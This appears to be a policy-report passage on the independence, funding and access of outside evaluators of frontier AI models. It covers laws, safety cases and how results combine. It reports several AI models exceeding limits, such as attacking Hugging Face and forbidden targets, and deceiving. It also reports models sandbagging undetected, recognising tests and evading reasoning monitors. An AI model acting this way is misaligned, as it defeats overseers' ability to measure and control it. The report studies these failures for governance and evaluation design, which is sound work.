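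AISI also depends on the American government. TVN24's *Apel w sprawie AI. Pionierzy chcą nowego organu* reports that the Trump administration lifted a block on supplying American developers' models to AISI about a month after the developers signed a White House agreement on safety. While the block was in place, those developers could not have relied on AISI to test their models, however much funding Britain gave it.

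Adan and colleagues separate the power to design an evaluation from control over the resources it needs, such as computers, money and access to models. They looked at who held each in three joint testing exercises by the international network of government institutes. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the 2025 exercise on agents, but the records don't show it running a model in any of the three. They don't show Canada's institute running one either, so a lack of money can't be the whole explanation. The records also don't show whether either country wanted a bigger role.

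This division of labour can affect the results. The automatic graders in the agent exercise were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan staff were well placed to spot mistakes in Kiswahili, but the lead institute controlled the grading tools.

Adan and colleagues also studied 12 African evaluation projects. Teams that designed an evaluation without controlling what it ran on never had more than partial independence. This is partly true by definition, since the study counts the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence, but the distinction still works well for frontier AI. Adan and colleagues treat a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control, because no supplier can take it back during the funded period, but a supplier's free credits as only partly under the evaluator's control. By that rule, METR controls its salaries and test designs, but not the unreleased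 models it tests.

Developers can refuse evaluators access to a model unless its weights are open. DeepSeek, for example, could not have stopped CAISI from testing V4 Pro or repeating the test, because anyone could download the weights.

### Where staff come from and go next

Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI. Many of them know people at AI companies. METR disclosed in one report that some of those involved had close personal relationships with AI company staff. It says it now has a conflict-of-interest policy that balances the skills a project needs against possible bias.

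David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, and others have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Refusing a company's money does not answer that criticism, but METR's findings on Anthropic are some evidence against a strong bias. METR rejected the company's argument about automated research in May 2026, and in November it found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed a threshold the company said it had not crossed.

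Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British consultancy in system safety, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have met during their careers. Such contacts can also help an evaluator. Mikita Balesni worked on scheming at Apollo before he joined OpenAI, and someone with that background knows what outsiders need to ask for. He was one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that he believes he was dismissed because of how he communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this.

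The prospect of a future job with a developer may compromise an evaluator's independence more than past employment there does. It gives the evaluator a reason to avoid offending the developer, and a disclosure of past employment would not reveal it.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether the way auditors are chosen and paid changes what they report comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required many polluting plants to have an outside audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator that tested a different system.

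The experiment covered 473 plants. The researchers picked about half of them at random for the new system, which had four parts:

- Plants no longer chose their auditors, who came to them by random assignment.
- A central fund paid every auditor the same fixed fee.
- Other technicians went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements, which are known as back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

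Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in the air, when 59% actually did. Many of their reported readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within a limit. The plants then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the differences between plants, and the worst polluters cut the most.

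Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly only at the plants under the new system. They evidently knew how to measure pollution, so incentives explain their false readings better than incompetence does.

The Gujarat experiment gives good reason to worry about any arrangement in which a developer both chooses and pays its evaluator, but the details transfer less well to AI. The experiment changed payment, assignment and checking together, so it can't show that a central fund would work on its own. Gujarat's plants also had to accept whichever auditor they were assigned, whereas an AI developer in a voluntary scheme could drop out.

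Back-checks also require a question with a right answer. A second team can measure the smoke from the same chimney, or rerun a hacking exercise on the same checkpoint if the developer has kept it. But if METR judges that a risk is low and another team disagrees, the disagreement doesn't show that either is dishonest.

Back-checks also deter cheating better when auditors do many audits. Suppose a regulator checks one reading or report in five at random. An auditor who falsifies ten readings has about an 11% chance of escaping every check (0.8¹⁰), while an AI evaluator who softens one important report has an 80% chance of escaping.

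There is no comparable evidence that AI evaluators invent results. They seem more likely to show a subtler bias, by choosing a narrower question or leaving out an awkward point. METR's Frontier Risk Report, for example, omitted some minor unflattering claims, and rechecking the published numbers would not reveal such omissions.

### Accenture as evaluator and business partner

On 18 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Accenture, through its AI business Faculty, would evaluate Anthropic's models from inside the company. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. If the spending is spread evenly, each would invest at least $200 million a year, roughly twice AISI's annual budget.

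Accenture was already a close partner of Anthropic, which had announced a joint business group the previous December and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude (Anthropic, 2025). Accenture therefore earns money by helping other businesses use the models that Faculty is to evaluate. A finding that Claude is unsafe could reduce Accenture's sales, even if Anthropic accepted the finding.

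On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter with three minimum conditions for independence: frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, the evaluator should have no other significant business with them, and no payment or other reward should depend on its findings. Accenture appears to fail the second condition. NPR found that neither company's announcement addressed the conflict, and it received no response from Anthropic to its request for comment.

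Anthropic says it is paying Accenture directly because the work is important and urgent, and that governments or a pooled fund should pay in the long run. It also argues that Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI will improve the evaluations. These are reasonable grounds for hiring Accenture to find faults, but weaker grounds for treating its approval as independent evidence, since Anthropic could commission the same work as consulting.

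The critics also have an interest in the dispute. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes the letter as the work of a group of evaluators, who might lose influence if companies turn to a large consulting firm. Their conditions still seem right, but their ban on contingent rewards affects nonprofits too. If a developer invites back only the evaluators whose reports it likes, access to the next model is a reward that depends on the findings.

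The condition on ownership could also matter at OpenAI. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, now one of its four embedded assessors, for over $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined. If Goodfire had accepted, its work at OpenAI would have become internal testing.

### What could make evaluators more independent

A pooled fund would make an evaluator's income less dependent on any single developer. Developers could pay a levy into the fund, and a regulator or an independent body could spend the money. Even a small levy might raise a substantial sum. If developers with combined annual revenue of $100 billion paid 0.1%, the fund would receive $100 million a year. But a developer that could still pick its evaluator would keep much of its influence, because evaluators would compete to be picked.

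Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers could pay instead. An insurer loses money if an evaluator underestimates a risk, so it wants an accurate assessment. This arrangement works best for losses that are common enough to price. An insurer may have little reason to care about a catastrophe large enough to bankrupt it. Brundage and colleagues recommend more research rather than any one payment model, since there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work.

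Random assignment takes the choice of evaluator away from the developer, but it requires several evaluators who can do the same job. Apollo specialises in deception and SecureBio in biology, so neither could replace the other in a random draw. If only two organisations could assess a particular risk, a developer would soon know both well. A regulator could instead choose the evaluator itself, or let the developer reject one candidate for security reasons and then draw at random from the rest.

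Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods to stop people from moving straight from a developer to an evaluator, or the other way. But METR recruits from the same small group of people as the companies do, and someone who had to spend a year out of work before returning to a developer might never join METR. A shorter ban on assessing a former employer, or on joining a company one has just assessed, would be less of a burden. Apollo's rule on financial interests is even less of a burden, but it doesn't cover friendships or hopes of a job.

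Accreditation would give evaluators something to lose besides a developer's goodwill. Brundage and colleagues propose a programme with several levels of certificate and a body that audits the auditors, modelled on the American body that oversees financial auditors. It could revoke the accreditation of an evaluator that approved everything. However, it would need standards to identify bad work, and standards for AI evaluation are still at an early stage. Strict entry rules could also shut out newcomers and leave developers with even fewer evaluators.

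None of these measures guarantees access to the next model. Adan and colleagues therefore call for renewable, multi-year access, including access to model internals where a test needs it. For a frontier evaluator, such access might matter more than a change in who pays, because METR already has its own money and still depends on an invitation. A developer could promise access by contract, but only a law could stop it from declining to renew the contract after a bad report.

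### What the law adds

The main rules and commitments differ more in what developers must disclose than in who chooses the evaluator:

| Instrument | Who appoints the evaluator | Access it guarantees | What developers must publish | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Developer | Adequate access, information, time and resources | Summaries of safety documents, where needed to assess or reduce risk | EU duties began in August 2025, and enforcement in August 2026 |
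| California's SB 53 | Developer, if it wants one | None | A safety framework, and how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developer, if it wants one | None | Similar to California | From January 2027 |
| White House Accord | Developer | Left open | Left open | Signed on 29 September 2026 |

The EU code goes furthest, as Appendix 3.5 of its safety and security chapter commits developers to having qualified independent outsiders evaluate models that could pose systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms. Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to show that they meet their duties under the EU AI Act. According to Brundage and colleagues, many developers had signed by January 2026, but Meta and the Chinese companies had not.

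The appendix lets a developer skip the outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the full process. This saves effort on minor updates, but small increases in risk could add up over several models. The second is when the developer searches early and finds nobody qualified, for instance after a public call lasting 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Developers may use this second exception often because so few evaluators are available, and they judge for themselves who is qualified.

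California's SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework, which must include a description of how they use outside assessors. A developer that hardly uses them can comply by saying so. But the law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, so a developer that exaggerates its outside testing takes a legal risk.

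SB 53 also protects employees who report serious dangers to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. It does not extend this protection to reports made to private evaluators, so an OpenAI employee who told Apollo about a faulty monitor would have less protection than one who told California's Attorney General.

New York amended its RAISE Act to follow California's law closely, but developers in New York must report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Incident reports can give an outside evaluator something to investigate, but the Act doesn't give the evaluator access to the company's records.

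Two other California proposals from 2025 deal with the evaluators themselves. SB 813, in its original form, would have let the state license private bodies to certify AI developers, and would have given certified developers a defence in some lawsuits. Developers would have had a strong reason to seek certification, but also to look for the most lenient certifier, so the state would have needed to be willing to revoke licences. AB 1405 proposed a modest form of accreditation, with a public register of AI auditors and a way to report misconduct.

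Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord, agreeing to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. But the accord is voluntary and has no means of enforcement. CNBC points out that it is still undecided who will fund these evaluators, what access they will have and whom they will report to. OpenAI could therefore present its four narrow pilots as part of its commitments under the accord.

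A lawsuit can uncover more than any of these agreements, because a court can order a company to hand over records, including some it would never show an evaluator. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and ITPro reports that the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". But a court order comes after the harm, and a case may take years.

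Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other scientists from 34 countries want a new institution to set safety standards for the whole industry and keep a register of serious incidents. In an open letter about a month after the accord, they argued that voluntary commitments are not enough. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, thinks the AI Act is already sufficient to manage the risk of uncontrolled systems. Yann LeCun did not sign the letter and says the recent incidents were mainly engineering mistakes. Even if he is right, outsiders need access to a company's records to tell an engineering mistake from a misaligned model, and the American laws compared here let the company decide whether to grant that access.

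## How developers use outside results, and how several results add up

Even an independent evaluator with good access has no say in how much its results count in a developer's decision to release a model. Developers often cite several evaluators for the same model, but several results may provide little more evidence than one if the same flaw affects them all.

### OpenAI's three kinds of outside work

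OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) divides the company's work with outsiders into independent evaluations, methodology reviews and expert probing.

In an independent evaluation, an outside team uses its own methods to test an early checkpoint of a model. For GPT-5, such teams tested hacking, scheming, long autonomous tasks and laboratory planning. The cybersecurity and biology teams tested the model with and without its safeguards, and several other teams could read its chain of thought.

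In a methodology review, outsiders check experiments that OpenAI has run. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI wanted to know whether someone could fine-tune it to make it dangerous in biology or cybersecurity. Few outsiders have the equipment for such an experiment, so OpenAI did the fine-tuning and reviewers spent several weeks examining the methods and results. OpenAI changed its procedure in response and published its reasons for rejecting some of the advice. The reviewers could find mistakes in the argument, but they added no new test score, so a reader shouldn't count their review as a second test.

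In expert probing, biology specialists tried their own scenarios on versions of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent that did not refuse harmful requests. They rated how much the models would help an expert like themselves and how much they would help a novice. This method is quicker than an uplift study but less reliable, because experts may not remember which steps a novice finds hard.

OpenAI offers to pay all these outsiders, though some decline, and says payment never depends on the result. Contract excerpts it published in 2025 require evaluators to get its written approval before publishing anything and to treat findings from any unreleased version of a model as confidential. A result from an early checkpoint could therefore stay confidential even after a later version was released. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and METR, Apollo and Irregular have all published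 their own accounts after such a review.

When a result appears only in the developer's document, important details may be missing. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares such documents with STREAM, a checklist for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. OpenAI's report on its o3 model at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one test, but only 8 of 22 for another. No test in Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met more than 5 of 19. Developers also report the same benchmarks, including SecureBio's virology test, in different ways, so two scores with the same label may not be comparable.

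### A safety case before training continues

On 28 September 2026, two months after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documents "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. This would move the safety argument much earlier. The documents would ideally be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

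The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the guidelines under three headings:

- **Alignment training:** remove tasks that reward cheating, keep automatic graders from reading the chain of thought, and set limits on how often the model may recognise tests before the run has to stop.
- **Containment:** have checkpoints from the training run attack the sandboxes (isolated computer environments) that are supposed to hold them.
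- **Monitoring:** keep records that nobody can alter, and watch the agents live with a system that can pause a run and alert staff.

A fixed limit could make an outside result harder for a developer to ignore. Suppose training must stop if the model recognises more than 10% of realistic tests as tests. If OpenAI measures 6% and an outside evaluator with better tests measures 25%, the company has to stop the run or explain publicly why it rejects the higher figure.

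The guidelines did not cover how OpenAI uses its models internally or releases them. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review both before a model moved from research to internal use and before its public release. The company names its own Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board as the reviewers.

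Outsiders may get a larger role in this. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* reports that OpenAI's September plan for outside assessments put the review of its safety cases first, ahead of safeguards, capabilities and serious incidents. But OpenAI, as quoted by thezvi, describes the four pilots it announced in November as "complementing our safety cases". That description doesn't commit OpenAI to having any outsider judge a whole case.

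### Tracing the results for GPT-6 Astra

The outside tests of GPT-6 Astra show how differently results can bear on a decision. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* on 3 September 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, by the analyst firm Futurum Group, summarises AISI's and Apollo's findings, and Irregular published its own scores in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

| Evaluator | What it tested | Result | Claim it bears on | Could it have changed the decision? | Own account |
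|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular | Hacking skills | 100% on network attacks, 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, 52% on evading detection | Weakens any claim that the model is unable to cause serious cyber harm | Hardly, because OpenAI already rated the model Critical | Yes |
| AISI | Whether the model stays within its assigned task | Sometimes attacked targets outside the task, in simulation | Weakens the claim that the model is trustworthy | Yes, but at OpenAI's discretion | Yes, on 28 September |
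| Apollo | Deception, including falsifying data | Falsified data much less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, but not all results were favourable | Gives limited support to the claim that the model is trustworthy | Yes, but at OpenAI's discretion | Summary in the system card |

Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model that reaches the High capability threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. The framework has no level above Critical, so even the highest cyber score could not have triggered further requirements for Astra.

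Irregular found that Astra could consistently find and exploit serious flaws but had not successfully attacked fully hardened targets. The second finding could support a narrow inability claim, but that depends on what "fully hardened" means, because Astra later succeeded on AISI's Zero Energy range.

AISI's finding was more about the model's behaviour than its skill. According to Futurum Group, Astra sometimes carried out simulated supply-chain attacks even when its instructions explicitly stated the task's limits. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off, Astra completed such an attack on forbidden targets in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI published the finding 25 days after the system card.

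Apollo may have had only about three days for its work, according to the software company MindStudio. That is less than the four business days SecureBio got.

The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework set no threshold for AISI's result or Apollo's. It listed sandbagging and undermining safeguards as research categories, for which OpenAI was still developing tests. A bad result in these categories did not automatically require OpenAI to act, although it still could.

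OpenAI did act on its own tests of the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and cancelled its release. In thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explains that the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and more likely to go ahead without permission. AISI had found a weakness of the same general kind in GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released.

The two decisions may be consistent, because the tests differed and customers get the model with its classifiers on. But without a threshold agreed in advance, nobody outside OpenAI can tell what result from AISI would have delayed the release. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that outside assessments may achieve little if their findings have little influence on real decisions.

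Outside results seem more likely to lead developers to change a model's safeguards than to stop its release. For example, OpenAI fixed the weaknesses AISI had found in GPT-5. Patricia Paskov, of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, described the process to NPR as a cycle of tests and fixes that ends with a decision on whether to release the model.

Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The caution was about OpenAI's own alignment tests, but it also applies to any outside test that finds no failures.

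OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) separates the tests used to judge each threshold from "additional informational assessments", which helps readers see which results could have changed OpenAI's classification of the model. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes the description of a test by an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, in which the model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory. OpenAI calls the test exploratory, which suggests that a high score by itself would not have moved the model across a threshold.

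### What developers have promised

Developers mostly use outside testing voluntarily. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares three companies' policies. All three "express intentions to explore" forms of accountability such as oversight by third parties or boards, but a company can keep that promise without ever giving outsiders access.

Two later reviews graded more companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored companies' written commitments, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) looked mainly at what companies do.

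| | Stelling and colleagues | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Date | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| Companies | 12 | 9 |
| Basis | 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power | 37 indicators in six areas, from public documents and a survey of the companies |
| Who graded | Staff of SaferAI, a nonprofit | Seven outside experts, whose grades the institute averaged |
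| Highest | Anthropic, 34% | Anthropic, C+ |
| Median | 18% | D- |
| Lowest | Cohere, 8% | Mistral, F |

Neither overall score measures how firmly a company has committed to outside testing. On related points, Stelling and colleagues found that seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. A company that matched the best competitor on each criterion would score 54%, so the low scores don't simply reflect what is possible.

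Three of the six risk assessment indicators in the Future of Life Institute's index concern outsiders: independent review of the developer's tests, external testing before release, and rewards for people who report flaws. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all received a C+ for risk assessment. OpenAI ranked first, partly because it worked with a variety of outside testers. Meta received a D+, xAI a D-, and the other four developers an F.

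These grades also depend on the companies' internal tests, and each expert could weight the indicators as they liked. Elsewhere in the index, companies get credit for answering the institute's own survey, which has little to do with how safe their models are.

The two reviews suggest that the leading companies use outside testing more than their frameworks require. That is good for the models already tested, but it gives little assurance that the next one will be. The index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development unilaterally if they approached a danger threshold.

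### When two results count as one

Several evaluators can miss the same dangerous ability for the same reason. They may all receive a checkpoint weaker than the released model, use the same questions with the same faulty answer key, have only a few days to test, or lack permission to fine-tune the model. If they all test only the final checkpoint, as Apollo Research says was common until recently, adding more evaluators cannot catch harm that occurs during training.

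The model itself can also cause several evaluators to make the same mistake. OpenAI reports that when it deliberately pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform in tests without the monitors noticing. Evaluators who rely on reading the model's reasoning might therefore all miss the same sandbagging. thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests.

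In the earlier illustration, the first test missed 80 of 200 dangerous models because of weak elicitation or sandbagging. It also found no dangerous capability in 760 safe models, so a model with that result had a 9.5% chance of being dangerous.

Now a second evaluator tests the remaining models, with the same error rates but a fully independent method. Of the 760 safe models, 95% fail again, which leaves 722. Of the 80 dangerous ones, 40% fail again, which leaves 32. The chance that a model is dangerous after failing both tests is

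32 / (722 + 32) ≈ 4.2%.

Suppose instead that most of the errors have a shared cause, such as a model's ability to recognise both tests. This cause makes both tests miss the same 70 of the 200 dangerous models, or 35%. To keep each test's overall miss rate at 40%, each must also miss 10 of the other 130, or one in 13, for reasons specific to that test.

After the first test, 80 dangerous models remain, exactly as before. The second test again misses all 70 that the shared cause hides, and one in 13 of the other ten, or about 0.8. That leaves 70.8 dangerous models, and the chance is

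70.8 / (722 + 70.8) ≈ 8.9%.

The second test removed only about nine dangerous models instead of 48. A third test with the same blind spot would slightly raise the chance that a remaining model is dangerous, to about 9.3%, because it would again miss all 70 hidden models while mistakenly flagging and removing about 5% of the safe ones.

A different kind of test could help far more. Suppose the second evaluator can fine-tune the models, and so misses only 5% of the dangerous ones, whether or not they sandbag. Only four of the 80 would remain, and the chance would fall to about 0.6%. All these rates are invented, and nobody has measured how often real evaluators share a blind spot. A developer with room for one more evaluator should still prefer one with different access and methods to one that repeats existing tests.

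The problem mainly affects results where evaluators found nothing, because one confirmed cyberattack built by the model outweighs any number of failed attempts to get it to build one.

OpenAI's power to approve publications could also give several reports a common bias. If it approved favourable reports more readily, four reassuring reports on a model would be weaker evidence than they seemed. There is no public evidence that it does this, but readers can't easily check, because they don't see the reports it rejects. Evaluators could help by registering each test publicly before they start.

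### Who has to prove what

Some campaigners for stricter AI rules think outside testing does more harm than good. Many leading experts have warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, so the campaigners argue that a company should have to show its work is safe before it continues. They say outside testing shifts the burden of proof to evaluators, who often rely on donated or public money, because development goes ahead unless they show that a particular model is dangerous. They add that the company gets good publicity if the evaluator finds nothing, and doesn't have to stop even if the result is worrying.

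Defenders reply that evaluators' work helped bring about binding rules, and that lawmakers find it easier to require tests that already exist. METR says it introduced the idea of frontier safety policies in 2023, and companies then began to write them. Stelling and colleagues note that California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice now both require such policies from the companies they cover. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company intends to meet both sets of rules. This history shows that evaluators' ideas shaped the laws, though not that the laws would have failed without the evaluators.

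The laws don't fully resolve the objection. The American laws leave outside testing optional, and SB 53's fines also apply when a company breaks its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company that firmly promises outside testing therefore takes a legal risk that it can avoid by writing that it "may consider" such testing.

Drug regulation has gone further. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, the United States began to require proof that a new drug worked before anyone could sell it. Regulators could enforce this because there were accepted methods for testing drugs, which supports the defenders' case for developing AI tests early. But it took a disaster to change the law, which supports the campaigners' view that good tests are not enough.

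The objection is strongest against a bare test result. It is weaker against a safety case, where the developer has to make the argument and an outside test is only one way to challenge it. OpenAI's September proposal accepts this principle for training. The company also calls for mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). Until such rules exist, OpenAI writes the case and decides whether it is good enough, so an outsider who finds a serious flaw can publish it only if the contract allows, and cannot stop the training run.
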